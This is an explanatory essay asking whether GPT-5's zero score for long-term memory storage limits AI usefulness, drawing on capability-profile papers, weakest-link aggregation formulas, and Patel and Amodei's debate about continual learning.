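# Does an AI system's weakest ability limit its usefulness?

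## Capability profiles and the inference from the lowest score

A capability profile is a set of scores for one AI system's separate abilities, such as reasoning, vision and memory. Psychologists have long described people in this way. The method suits AI systems because their abilities are jagged, with some scores far above human level and others far below it. One very low score can make that ability look like the main limit on a system's usefulness. If a system reads, writes and calculates as well as an educated adult but cannot remember anything from the day before, better memory seems likely to make it much more useful. Whether it would depends on what the scores measure and on how abilities combine in actual work.

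### Ten abilities and one zero

The best-known capability profile comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI with the breadth of human intelligence, but people use the term loosely. The paper defines it as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking, and divides that thinking into ten abilities.

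The ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists built by factor analysis. They gave people many different tests, looked at which scores rose and fell together, and inferred a common ability behind each cluster. The map has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities beneath it, and more than 80 narrow ones at the bottom. One standard version lists sixteen broad abilities (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*). Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and adapted the rest. They gave each ability a tenth of the total score, with 100% standing for AGI, and scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

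| Ability (10% each) | What the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that learned routines do not solve | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in active attention | 2% | 4% |
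| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent and accurate recall of stored knowledge | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Simple tasks done quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-4 had four zeros. GPT-5 has one, and it is the only ability in which neither model scored at all.

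Memory stands out as GPT-5's lowest score partly because of how the abilities are divided. GPT-5 also scores zero on many parts of the other nine abilities, including visual reasoning, rhythm, musical judgement, seven of the ten speed tests, and avoiding hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). Points from other parts of the same ability hide these zeros. If avoiding hallucinations were an eleventh ability, memory would no longer be the only one with the lowest score. Pass marks also hide partial success. One spatial memory test requires more than 90% on the MindCube Tiny benchmark. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), which one of the 33 authors co-wrote, reports that GPT-5 reached 59.7% on MindCube, well above GPT-4o's 38.8%. A score like that would still earn no points on the spatial memory test.

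In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose a different set of ten mental faculties, including attention, metacognition and social cognition, with learning and memory listed separately. They would score a system on each faculty by the percentage of people it outperforms. So far they have drawn profiles only for hypothetical systems.

The well-known score of zero belongs to GPT-5, a model more than a year old. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and appears to be the latest model with a score on the original ten abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues list only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, and Jolakoski and colleagues still used the GPT-5 figures when they needed a profile of a frontier model for a paper dated September 2026. In *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 with suitable software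 around it would do better, "especially for memory", but he gives no score. Also in September 2026, the AGI Society, the body behind a long-running AGI conference, reviewed the public evidence on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*. It found strong results on many benchmarks, but also dimensions of general intelligence on which nobody had directly evaluated the model.

### What the memory-storage tests require

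Hendrycks and colleagues define long-term memory storage as the ability to acquire, consolidate and keep new information from recent experience. They divide its ten points among three kinds of recall.

Associative memory, worth four points, is the ability to link previously unrelated things. The system is given the names, ages, occupations and hobbies of several invented people and must later say which one is the botanist. It must also match voices and faces to names. Other tasks require it to keep applying a user's preferences, such as always using the Oxford comma, without a reminder, and to carry out a named procedure it was taught earlier, such as a made-up cipher.

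Meaningful memory, worth three points, is recall of the gist. The system reads a new 3,000-word story or watches a film and later answers questions about the plot and the characters' motives. It must also remember the order of events, such as whether a user talked about one subject before or after another.

Verbatim memory, also worth three points, is the exact recall of material such as a phone number, a limerick, a short proof or a circuit diagram. Given a set of 10 to 20 words, the system must recall at least 90% of them, and at least 90% of the words it names must be from the set.

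In every test, the tester disables external tools and asks the questions in a new session, separate from the one in which the system met the material. In most of the examples, the questions come after "48 hours' worth of experiences" or a week's worth, so the delay is mainly an amount of intervening input rather than elapsed time. The instructions give internet search as the example of an external tool, but it is unclear from them whether a product's own file of notes about the user also counts.

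The test uses a new session because a model could otherwise answer from its context window, the text and other input it can attend to at one time, and the tester would be measuring working memory. It excludes tools for a similar reason, as a psychologist takes away a patient's notebook before testing their memory. The whole battery is meant to test whether a system has the underlying ability, not whether it can get the answer some other way.

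Under these conditions, a zero does little more than describe how the models work. As Khoja and Hiscott put it, current models are "frozen" after training, and they reset with every new session. Conversations don't change the model, so the bare model carries nothing over from one to the next. GPT-5 still scores nine out of ten for general knowledge and has full marks for working memory in text, so the zero doesn't mean that it lacks knowledge or loses track within a session.

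### Abilities, tasks and jobs

An ability is a general capacity of a system. A task is a piece of work with an output, and there are often several ways to do it, which draw on different abilities. A job is a set of tasks that an employer gives to one worker, along with responsibility for how those tasks fit together.

Abilities, tasks and jobs are easy to confuse, as one of the sample questions for memory storage shows. A user asks the system to format a balance sheet to match a new standard that they discussed earlier in the week. The question tests whether the system has retained the standard. The task, however, is to produce a correctly formatted balance sheet, and a system that remembers nothing can do that if the accountant pastes the standard into the request. The accountant's job includes this task and many others, such as noticing that the standard has changed.

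In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) sorts definitions of AGI by what each counts as an achievement, such as a profile of abilities, performance on tasks, or the replacement of paid labour. He then tests the claim that AGI has already arrived against each definition, using sources from 2024 and 2025. The claim fails on the ability-based definition, but a low ability score does not settle whether it holds on the economic one. That remains undecided because there was too little evidence about AI replacing workers.

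Hendrycks and colleagues agree, writing that their measurement is not "a direct predictor of automation or economic diffusion" and leaving economic measurement to other work. Yet they also call memory storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck for current models. A zero for memory rules out a score of 100% by arithmetic, but their further claim that it limits how useful a system is is an empirical one, which the score table cannot establish.

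The concept of a binding constraint is useful for that second claim. It is a limit that, if loosened with all else unchanged, would let the system achieve more. In an invented example, a company uses an AI system to turn scanned delivery notes into entries in a stock database, and each note comes from a different sender. The system has GPT-5's profile, with 10 for reading and writing, 4 for vision and 0 for memory storage, and it misreads three notes in every ten. With a perfect memory it would still misread three in ten, because no note helps it read the next. Vision is the binding constraint, even though memory storage has the lowest score, because improving vision until the system misread only one note in ten would give the company nine correct entries instead of seven.

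Now suppose a clerk must approve every entry and can approve 200 a day, while the system prepares 1,000. Better vision no longer raises the number of approved entries, as long as the clerk already has 200 good ones to approve each day. The limit is the clerk's time, which a capability profile of the system does not include.

### The inference and its four assumptions

How much a zero matters depends on how the scores are combined. If they are added, a zero lowers the total by ten points. Jolakoski and colleagues reduce the profile to a single ratio of machine to human capability, which is 0.543 with the two long-term memory abilities included and 0.719 without them, so the memory scores lower the ratio considerably but don't determine it. If a system is only as good as its worst ability, a single zero makes the overall score zero. Khoja and Hiscott come close to this view when they write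 that the full system is "arguably only as strong as its weakest link", an idea the original paper expresses by comparison with an engine.

Taken literally, the weakest-link rule cannot be right. GPT-4 and GPT-5 share the same lowest score, so the rule would make them equally capable, although one has more than twice the other's total. A sensible version has to restrict itself to the abilities that a given piece of work requires. The inference then runs as follows:

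1. The lowest score in the profile of a leading AI system is its zero for long-term memory storage.
2. Much of the work that people want from AI requires long-term memory storage.
3. A system can do no more of a piece of work than the weakest of the required abilities allows.
4. Therefore long-term memory storage is the binding constraint on how useful AI systems are.

Simple arithmetic shows how strong premise 3 is. Let *s* be the level of an ability that the system has and *r* the level that one unit of output requires. If every required ability is indispensable, output can be no greater than the smallest ratio *s*/*r* among them. An ability with *r* = 0 sets no limit, however low its score, as with memory in the delivery notes example. But if *r* is above zero and *s* is zero, output is zero. So if a system with a zero for memory finishes work that seemed to need memory, at least one premise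 is false. The system in use may have more memory than the score suggests, another ability may have substituted for memory, or the work may not have needed memory in the form it took. The inference therefore depends on four assumptions: that none of these three explanations is true, and that nothing else sets a tighter limit.

The inference from the lowest score assumes that the score describes the system as people use it. Hendrycks and colleagues tested memory with external tools switched off, whereas a working system usually has a scaffold, meaning the software around the model, such as tools, notes, files and control loops. Scaffolds can change scores a lot. AGI Society reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments that come without instructions, the same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% with a standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning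 between requests. This doesn't measure memory storage, because carrying reasoning from one request to the next is much easier than remembering last week. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including built-in tools. They acknowledge the drawback that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its scaffold, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. This hardly matters for a question about usefulness, because an employer pays for the output, whichever part of the system produces it.

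The inference also assumes that no other ability can substitute for memory. Working memory is the obvious substitute, since users can load whole codebases into a long context window. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and object that this one is expensive and breaks down on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Their objection leaves room for the workaround on shorter tasks, so even on their account the assumption is safest for long ones.

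The inference from the lowest score also assumes that the work stays organised as it is. A project that one person keeps in their head for three months requires a good memory, but it requires much less if it is divided into short pieces with written instructions for each. Hospitals already do something like this when a night nurse works from the patient's chart instead of from memories of the day shift. Writing everything down takes time, and some knowledge is hard to write down, so how far the assumption fails will vary from job to job.

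Finally, the inference holds only if nothing else limits the system's usefulness before its lowest-scoring ability does. Todd lists learning from experience over more than about a week as a weakness of the models of early 2026, but he also lists web navigation, dealing with people who are trying to cheat the system, and knowing how confident to be. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of very specific facts without internet access. A firm that has to check every answer may gain more from reducing those hallucinations than from any improvement in memory. Burnell and colleagues add limits that are not purely cognitive, such as response speed and a system's propensities, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do. They also say that researchers have yet to show empirically how a weakness in any one faculty affects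 real-world performance.

Khoja and Hiscott single out memory because they expect ordinary engineering to close the other gaps and think this one needs a breakthrough. But the hardest gap to close isn't necessarily the one that limits usefulness most today. If they are right about the engineering, memory storage could become the main constraint once the other gaps have closed, even in work that something else limits more now.

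## The case that the weakest ability limits the whole system

If a system's other abilities depend on memory, improving them will do little good while memory stays at zero. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine. Overall intelligence corresponds to horsepower, the ten abilities are the parts that produce it, and a badly defective part limits the horsepower however well the other parts are tuned. They judge that several parts of current AI systems are defective in this way.

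The comparison is based on the fact that abilities are rarely used alone. Following a film takes hearing, vision and working memory, and advanced mathematics takes both reasoning and mathematical knowledge. A weakness in one ability can therefore look like a weakness in another. For example, Khoja and Hiscott suspect that models fail some visual logic puzzles because they misperceive the picture, even though they could do the reasoning.

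Hendrycks and colleagues compare an AI system's lack of memory storage to amnesia. A user who explains a project to the system on Monday has to explain it again on Tuesday, and improving the system's reasoning or writing doesn't shorten the explanation. They expect that a system with a total score of 90% but a zero for memory would still be "functionally impaired". They therefore recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

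A blocked fuel line stops an engine, but an engine with one dead cylinder out of eight still runs, with less power. Khoja and Hiscott note that the best language models do well enough for gold medals at the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics, even though they learn nothing lasting after their training ends. The lack of lasting memory clearly doesn't stop these models from solving problems of that kind, but it may make them much less useful for work that runs over many sessions.

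### Workarounds that hide a weakness

One reply to the amnesia argument is that people already get around the problem by giving the system the old material again. Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated this reply, and they object to such "capability contortions" partly because a strong ability that covers for a weak one makes a system look more general than it is.

Their main example is long context windows, which are expensive and, in their view, break down over days or weeks because the model has to find the few relevant lines in a growing amount of text.

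They also discuss retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the model's input. They think this hides two weaknesses: the model cannot reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no store of its own experience that it can update. In their view, looking up facts in a database is no substitute for learning from experience. Instead, they suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, the numbers set during training, from new experience.

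Defenders of the weakest-link view can use the idea of contortions to answer many apparent counterexamples. A system that uses a long context window to handle a memory-heavy task for an hour may still fail at the same task over a month. But this answer works only if such workarounds do fail over longer periods. Hendrycks and colleagues give reasons to expect this but no measurements, and Khoja and Hiscott simply state that the long-context method is impractical over weeks or months.

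It is also hard to say which methods count as contortions. GPT-5 answered the test questions in "Auto" mode, in which it can reason at length in writing before it answers. Reasoning this way draws on fluent writing and takes time and computing power, yet the results count towards the reasoning score. The line between an ability and a workaround matters most to someone who wants to know how closely a system resembles a human mind, while an employer would mainly care whether the workaround is cheap and reliable.

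### The last gap to close

Khoja and Hiscott single out memory by elimination. For each ability in which GPT-5 lost points, they ask how large an advance is needed to close the gap. Some gaps need only ordinary research and engineering. Others need what they call a standard breakthrough, comparable to OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, or a paradigm shift, comparable to the pretrained Transformer models that today's systems build on.

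Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close almost every gap. On part of SPACE, a benchmark of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. They attribute the gaps in hearing to the large companies' priorities, since a startup, Sesame AI, had built much better voice models than any of them. Anthropic's Claude models already produced far fewer hallucinations than GPT-5. Their case is weakest for intuitive physics. On IntPhys 2, which tests whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than chance, and Khoja and Hiscott rely on general progress to raise the score.

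Memory storage is the exception because its score was zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5, which leaves no progress to extrapolate. Khoja and Hiscott think memory storage needs a standard breakthrough, perhaps lasting changes to a model's weights. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model with a total score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A system cannot pass 95% without earning more than half of the points for memory, so his forecast depends on that breakthrough happening.

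### Abilities that others depend on

Khoja and Hiscott rank gaps by how hard they are to close. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, ranks abilities by how much else depends on them. He points out that a slow system can still learn and reason if it has enough time. A system that retains nothing may be fast and well informed, but it cannot build on its experience. Giving every ability a tenth of the total treats these two failures alike.

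To explain the difference, Reynolds borrows the concept of a homeostatic property cluster from the philosophy of science, which is a set of properties that occur together because causal mechanisms keep them together. Biological species are the standard example, since common ancestry and interbreeding keep the many traits their members share from drifting apart. Reynolds argues that general intelligence likewise consists of abilities plus the mechanisms that hold them together under strain. When stress impairs someone's working memory, for instance, they can direct their attention more carefully and rely on what they already know. Some abilities in such a cluster matter more than others because the rest build on them. Reynolds counts memory storage among these, since people accumulate knowledge and skill through it.

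This account fits people better than it fits language models. People acquire general knowledge by storing it as they go, whereas a language model acquires most of it in training, before anyone uses the model. GPT-5 can therefore score nine out of ten for knowledge and zero for storage. In the stress example, one ability also compensates for another, and Reynolds accepts that the mechanisms of a cluster can partly replace each other. So even on his account, the weakest ability does not determine the level of the whole system.

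Reynolds does not single out memory in his weights either. Instead of equal weights, he suggests an illustrative set that draws on how closely each ability tracks general intelligence in people. Reasoning gets 14% of the total, general knowledge and mathematics get 13% each, and memory storage gets 7%, less than it would under equal weights. With these weights, GPT-5's total rises from 57% to about 64%. Reynolds offers them as a starting point. To improve them, he proposes experiments in which researchers impair one ability of an AI system and measure how far the others fall. Without such results, the claim that memory is especially central in AI systems rests mainly on an analogy with people.

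Reynolds also proposes a better test of whether a system keeps what it learns. The tester teaches the system new facts, procedures and concepts, tests it immediately, and then retests it after 24, 72 and 168 hours, each time in a fresh session without tools. Each later score divided by the first gives the proportion retained, and the average of these proportions is the system's index of durable learning. If a system scores 80% on an item at first and then 60%, 40% and 20%, it has retained 75%, 50% and 25%, so its index for that item is 0.5. With the immediate test, the tester can distinguish forgetting from never having learned, which isn't possible with a single delayed test.

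Reynolds would distinguish contortions from genuine help by testing a system with its scaffold intact, then impaired, then removed. If performance falls by less than 20 percentage points at each step, he treats the scaffold as extending an ability the system has. If it falls by more than 30 points or collapses, he treats the scaffold as a contortion. In his invented examples, one system goes from 80% to 70% to 65%, and the other from 80% to 45% to 20%. A firm could use this test to find out how much performance it would lose if its database failed. The test is less informative about how useful the system is while the database is working. Many competent people would fail it too; a bookkeeper, for example, cannot say what a customer owes without the ledger.

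Reynolds states what would count against his theory. He predicts that, among models with equal initial reasoning scores, those with poor retention will do much worse on new multi-step problems after 72 hours. There is good reason to doubt this, because a model whose weights no longer change will have the same weights after 72 hours, so the delay alone should not lower its score. He also predicts that improving a system's retention will improve its planning and tool use more than its speed or its answers to one-off factual questions. This result would support the weakest-link view better than the first. He reports no experiments on either prediction.

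### From the average to the minimum

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, turns the weakest-link idea into a formula. It uses the generalised mean, which raises each of the *n* scores to a power *p*, averages the results and then reverses the power:

M = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

When *p* = 1, the expression is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more, so a strength makes up for less of a weakness. At *p* = 0 the expression is undefined, but its limit is the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the scores. At *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls further it approaches the lowest score. For a system with two abilities, at 90% and 10%, the average is 50%, the geometric mean 30%, the harmonic mean 18% and the minimum 10%.

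Fourati applied the formula to the profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5, then averaged the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1 to get an overall score. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | *p* = 1 (average) | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 (geometric mean) | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 (harmonic mean) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

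On these figures GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI by the ordinary average and less than a quarter of the way by the overall score. (Fourati's average of 58 is a point above the published total.)

The 16 for GPT-5's geometric mean depends on how Fourati handles zeros. One of GPT-5's ten scores is zero, which would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaces each zero with a floor of one millionth. The choice of floor makes a large difference. Written as fractions of one, GPT-5's other nine published scores multiply to about 0.0073. With a floor of 1%, the tenth root of the full product is about 39%. With a floor of one millionth, it is about 15%, or 16% with Fourati's extra point. This matches his table if scores run from 0 to 1, as they do in the paper's appendix. The main text uses a scale from 0 to 100, on which a floor of one millionth would give about 10%.

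Raising the floor from 0.0001% to 1% adds about 23 points to GPT-5's geometric mean, even though the system itself hasn't changed. Improving its memory from 1% to 30% would add only about 16. Both floors are far smaller than the published scores can measure, because the smallest step in those scores is a tenth of an ability. The floor also affects the overall score, which would be about 36 instead of 24 with a floor of 1%.

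Fourati also calculates scores for a hypothetical "GPT-6?", which has GPT-5's profile but with memory storage raised to 30%. Its overall score is much higher than GPT-5's, but this follows from the formula and is not evidence that better memory would make a real system more capable. The formula also treats all abilities alike. If GPT-5 had scored 60% for memory storage and zero for hearing, instead of the reverse, every figure in its row of the table would be the same.

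Fourati supports the overall scores by comparing them with results on two difficult benchmarks. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, which is closer to GPT-5's overall score of 24 than to its average of 58. GPT-4 scored about 6% on the reasoning problems of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, close to its overall score of 7. This is weak evidence, because almost any measure stricter than the average would be closer to low benchmark scores. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle also comes with its own examples, so a lack of memory between sessions cannot explain the poor results.

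The measure becomes even stricter when Fourati also takes geometric means within each ability. GPT-5's scores for hearing and vision then fall from 60% and 40% to almost zero, and its reasoning score falls from 70% to 19%, because it scores zero on at least one subskill of each ability. Fourati concludes that even an overall score of 24 is generous. The same figures can also be evidence that the rule is too strict, since GPT-5 has full marks for speech recognition and a zero for rhythm does not stop it from transcribing a meeting.

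### What the choice of mean assumes

GPT-4 and GPT-5 have the same lowest score, so that score cannot explain why GPT-5 is more useful. GPT-4 scored zero for reasoning, vision and hearing, while GPT-5 scored above zero for each. GPT-5 can interpret a photograph, transcribe a talk and solve calculus problems, and GPT-4 scored zero on all three tasks.

Fourati recognises part of this problem and calls the minimum impractical, because it changes only when the lowest score does. The geometric mean separates the two models, but the size of the gap again depends on the floor. GPT-5's geometric mean is about four times GPT-4's with a floor of 1%, and about 66 times with a floor of one millionth. Limiting the weakest-link view to work that requires long-term memory avoids the problem, but the view is then no longer a claim about the whole system, and its importance depends on how much work requires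 such memory.

Strengths may make up for weaknesses in some tasks but not in others. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. Someone who tends to forget what they meant to do can make up for it with structured planning. But excellent spatial reasoning will not enable a person to drive if they have not learned the physical routines of driving.

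Their statistical model compares a system's level in each ability with the level that a test question demands. One parameter determines whether success depends on the average of these margins, the worst of them, or something in between. Suppose a system exceeds the demand by two units in each of two abilities and falls four units short in a third. In a simple version of the model, its chance of success is 50% if success depends on the average margin and about 2% if it depends on the worst one.

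To rate AI systems for different kinds of work, Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees which abilities mattered most in their jobs. They combined each system's ability scores using a weighted version of Fourati's generalised mean, with *p* = 0. They chose that value because it is a natural midpoint for their scale, and did not derive it from how AI systems perform at work. The combined scores are meant to help organisations decide what to try first, and do not give a probability of success.

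In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (July 2026), Reynolds argues that whether a gain in one ability may offset a failure in another depends on how the score will be used. Adding up scores for the abilities may be acceptable in a general description of a system, but a law firm cannot excuse an untraceable citation on the grounds that the system is good at arithmetic. Reynolds adds that the weights in such a sum express preferences about trade-offs and do not measure how important an ability is in general.

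He also questions whether the structure of human abilities carries over to AI systems. He reports that Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied 591 language models on 12 tests and found that models good at one test tended to be good at the others, as is true of people, but the researchers could not interpret the narrower groupings of abilities beneath that tendency. In a preliminary analysis of four benchmarks, Krakauer (2026) found that a single underlying factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models in 2023 and 2024, but only 64% after reasoning models arrived. This weakens one of Fourati's main arguments for a strict mean, that limited working memory or slow processing can hold back reasoning and learning in people. If abilities depend on one another differently in AI systems, and differently again in each generation, the human findings are little help in judging how much a zero in one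 ability limits GPT-5.

The analyst chooses *p* before calculating the score. Choosing a low value assumes that abilities mostly cannot substitute for one another, so the resulting low score is not evidence for that assumption.

### Testing the whole system

Burnell and colleagues judge a system by what it accomplishes, however it does so, which avoids the argument over contortions. They note that research on human memory is largely about mechanisms in the brain, such as short-term and long-term memory, which may have no counterpart in an AI system. They would instead measure how much information a system can keep track of, for how long and how accurately. By that measure, a system that answers correctly from its own built-in notes counts as remembering.

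Burnell and colleagues have practical reasons for testing a system together with its built-in tools. Developers often do not disclose how a system works inside, and its parts may be hard to separate. Even if a tester can isolate the model, the result may not represent the product people use. Burnell and colleagues add that the human brain also consists of connected modules with different functions. GPT-5 scored zero on a test without external tools, which does not show how a GPT-5 product with built-in notes would score under their approach.

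Burnell and colleagues worry that tools could "muddy" what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of its memory for historical events, the test measures only how well it searches. They leave the question of tools to be settled test by test, but ask at least that the people in the comparison group have the same ones. Their worry gives developers, at least, a reason to prefer the tool-free method of Hendrycks and colleagues. A developer who wants to repair a model's memory needs to know how it performs without help, because a good search tool could hide the fault.

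Although Burnell and colleagues judge whole systems, they hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any of their ten faculties will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. They also think a truly robust system must be able to keep learning and retain what it learns. But failing at some tasks is a much smaller limitation than the one in the engine analogy, where a single defective part holds back the whole machine. The hypothesis still lacks evidence, as do their more specific expectations that a system that plans badly will struggle with long tasks, and that one with poor social understanding will struggle in complicated dealings with people. They think anyone who wants to deploy a system should test it on the actual work and use the cognitive profile to help explain any failures.

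## Whether AI workers need to learn on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, also thinks that a lack of learning holds AI systems back, but he argues from his experience of trying to give them work rather than from a capability profile. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) describes spending more than a hundred hours on small tools for producing his show. He wanted language models to tidy up automatic transcripts, find clips worth posting and draft essays with him. These tasks are short and use only text, so they ought to suit a language model. He rated the results five out of ten and continued to hire people.

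He thinks this is because a model never gets better at the work he gives it. He argues that people are useful less because of their raw intelligence than because they build up context, examine their own failures and find small improvements as they practise. His editors worked out for themselves what his audience liked. A model has the same abilities on its hundredth transcript as on its first, and rewriting its standing instructions did little to change that.

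To show why instructions fall short, Patel imagines a saxophone teacher who gives each student one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes before trying. Nobody learns to play, however good the notes become. The example favours his argument because playing an instrument is a physical skill that is unusually hard to put into words, and because every student is a beginner. A language model working on a transcript has already been trained on a vast amount of edited text. It is more like an experienced player who has to learn how a new band likes its solos, and notes could help with that.

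Models adapt within a session. When Patel writes an essay with one, its first suggestions are bad and he rewrites them, but after about four paragraphs it begins to make good ones. It loses what it learned when the session ends. Software can compress a long session into a summary, but Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, then often undid hard-won improvements because the summary left out the reasons for them.

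Patel thinks AI systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after deployment and so improve with practice. This overlaps with long-term memory storage but is not the same. A system could get full marks for memory storage by recalling every word list and limerick in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, yet it might not be the editor Patel wants because its editing might not improve with practice. Patel argues from how jobs work, so he could be right even if the inference from GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage is a bad one.

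### Training a model for every small task

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, thinks that training a model separately for each task wouldn't be worthwhile. He describes a dinner where a biologist said that her work had recently involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that it would be easy to train a model for this because image classification was a textbook problem. Patel doesn't deny this, but he says the model would have to learn how this particular laboratory prepares its slides, and the laboratory's next small task would need another round of training. A person's tasks also change from day to day.

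Patel's argument is strongest for tasks that are rare or change often, and it weakens as custom training gets cheaper. Suppose, using invented figures, that custom training costs $20,000 and saves $5 of the biologist's time on each slide. The laboratory recovers its money after 4,000 slides. If it changes its staining method after 1,000, it loses $15,000, whereas a human assistant could probably learn the new stain from a few examples. But if the training cost only $2,000, the laboratory would break even after 400 slides.

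### Patel's forecasts

In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. His example was an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would. He gave the same odds that by 2028 an AI system could do a small business's taxes from start to finish. He thought that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. In December 2025 he expected AI companies to release an early form of continual learning the following year, but thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

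He has since made his timetable for AI as a whole much shorter. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November, Patel (2026) expects AI systems at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said this was most of a decade away. He changed his mind largely because of how quickly AI systems had begun solving famous problems in mathematics. He expects the same in AI research, where researchers can also measure many results directly, and he thinks automated research will then improve AI systems at everything else.

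Patel still gives the same account of what AI systems lack. In August 2026, he repeated the saxophone example in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* and said that AI systems cannot do whole jobs as competently as people if they can only pass text files from one session to the next. In late November, he said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, but "can't be my video editor" (Patel, 2026).

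He has given up one part of the argument, though. In December 2025 he found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build a human-like learner. He now expects something close to that. He still thinks a lack of continual learning limits AI systems in jobs like video editing, but he now thinks it may not stop them from doing the research that could remove the limit.

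### Learning within the context window

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, debated this with Patel in February 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He thinks AI systems may not need continual learning, because training already gives a model much broader knowledge than any employee has, and the model can pick up the rest from its context window. He compared this in-context learning to human learning on the job, but said it was a little weaker and more short-term. A context window of a million tokens (words and word fragments) holds as much as a person could read in days or weeks. He thought training and in-context learning might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and would at least get most of the way there.

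Patel asked when an AI system would be as skilled as his video editors are after six months on the job. Amodei imagined an AI editor that would learn before starting the work, by looking through earlier interviews and the history of edits, reading viewers' comments, and questioning Patel and his staff. He named reliable computer use as the obstacle. He recalled scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of that skill, rising from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in a year and a quarter.

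Patel replied that better computer use would not be enough, because he still hired people for tasks that involve only text. He rated models perhaps seven out of ten at choosing clips, but he had no way to coach them as he would an employee. Eight months earlier, he had rated their work on such tasks five out of ten. If these rough ratings are meaningful, the models had improved without learning on the job, because developers had released new ones. But a new release comes without knowledge of a particular podcaster's taste, so it cannot make up for everything that a human editor learns.

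Amodei's best evidence came from programming. Some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote any code, and he seldom heard complaints that Claude was unfamiliar with a codebase or hadn't worked at the company for a year. Patel thought programming was a special case because a codebase is a written memory of the project. Amodei thought this supported his own view that a model has learned in the context window if it can read in one session what a new engineer takes six months to learn. Reading does seem able to replace experience where people have written down what matters. A history of edits is less complete, because it may show which scenes an editor cut without showing why.

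They also disagreed about what developers' spending implies. Developers pay for many practice environments in which models learn to use tools such as a spreadsheet or a web browser. Patel had argued in December that this would be pointless if models were about to learn such things on the job. Amodei answered that Anthropic wants enough variety for the model to generalise and doesn't try to cover every skill. Language models began to generalise when developers moved from narrow collections of text to much of the internet. Patel had conceded that it makes sense to teach common tools once, during training, instead of again for every user.

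### How much work fits in fifteen million tokens

One proposal for replacing months of experience is a context window of 15 million tokens, to which the system adds 30,000 tokens a day:

15,000,000 ÷ 30,000 = 500 days

An English token is about three-quarters of a word, so 30,000 tokens are about 22,500 words. That would be a very full set of notes, but far less than everything a worker sees and hears in a day. In the interview with Amodei, Patel mentioned 10 million to 100 million tokens for six months of experience, or 80,000 to 800,000 tokens a day over 125 working days.

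| Tokens added per day | Days that fit in 1 million tokens | Days that fit in 15 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 33.3 | 500 |
| 80,000 | 12.5 | 187.5 |
| 800,000 | 1.3 | 18.8 |

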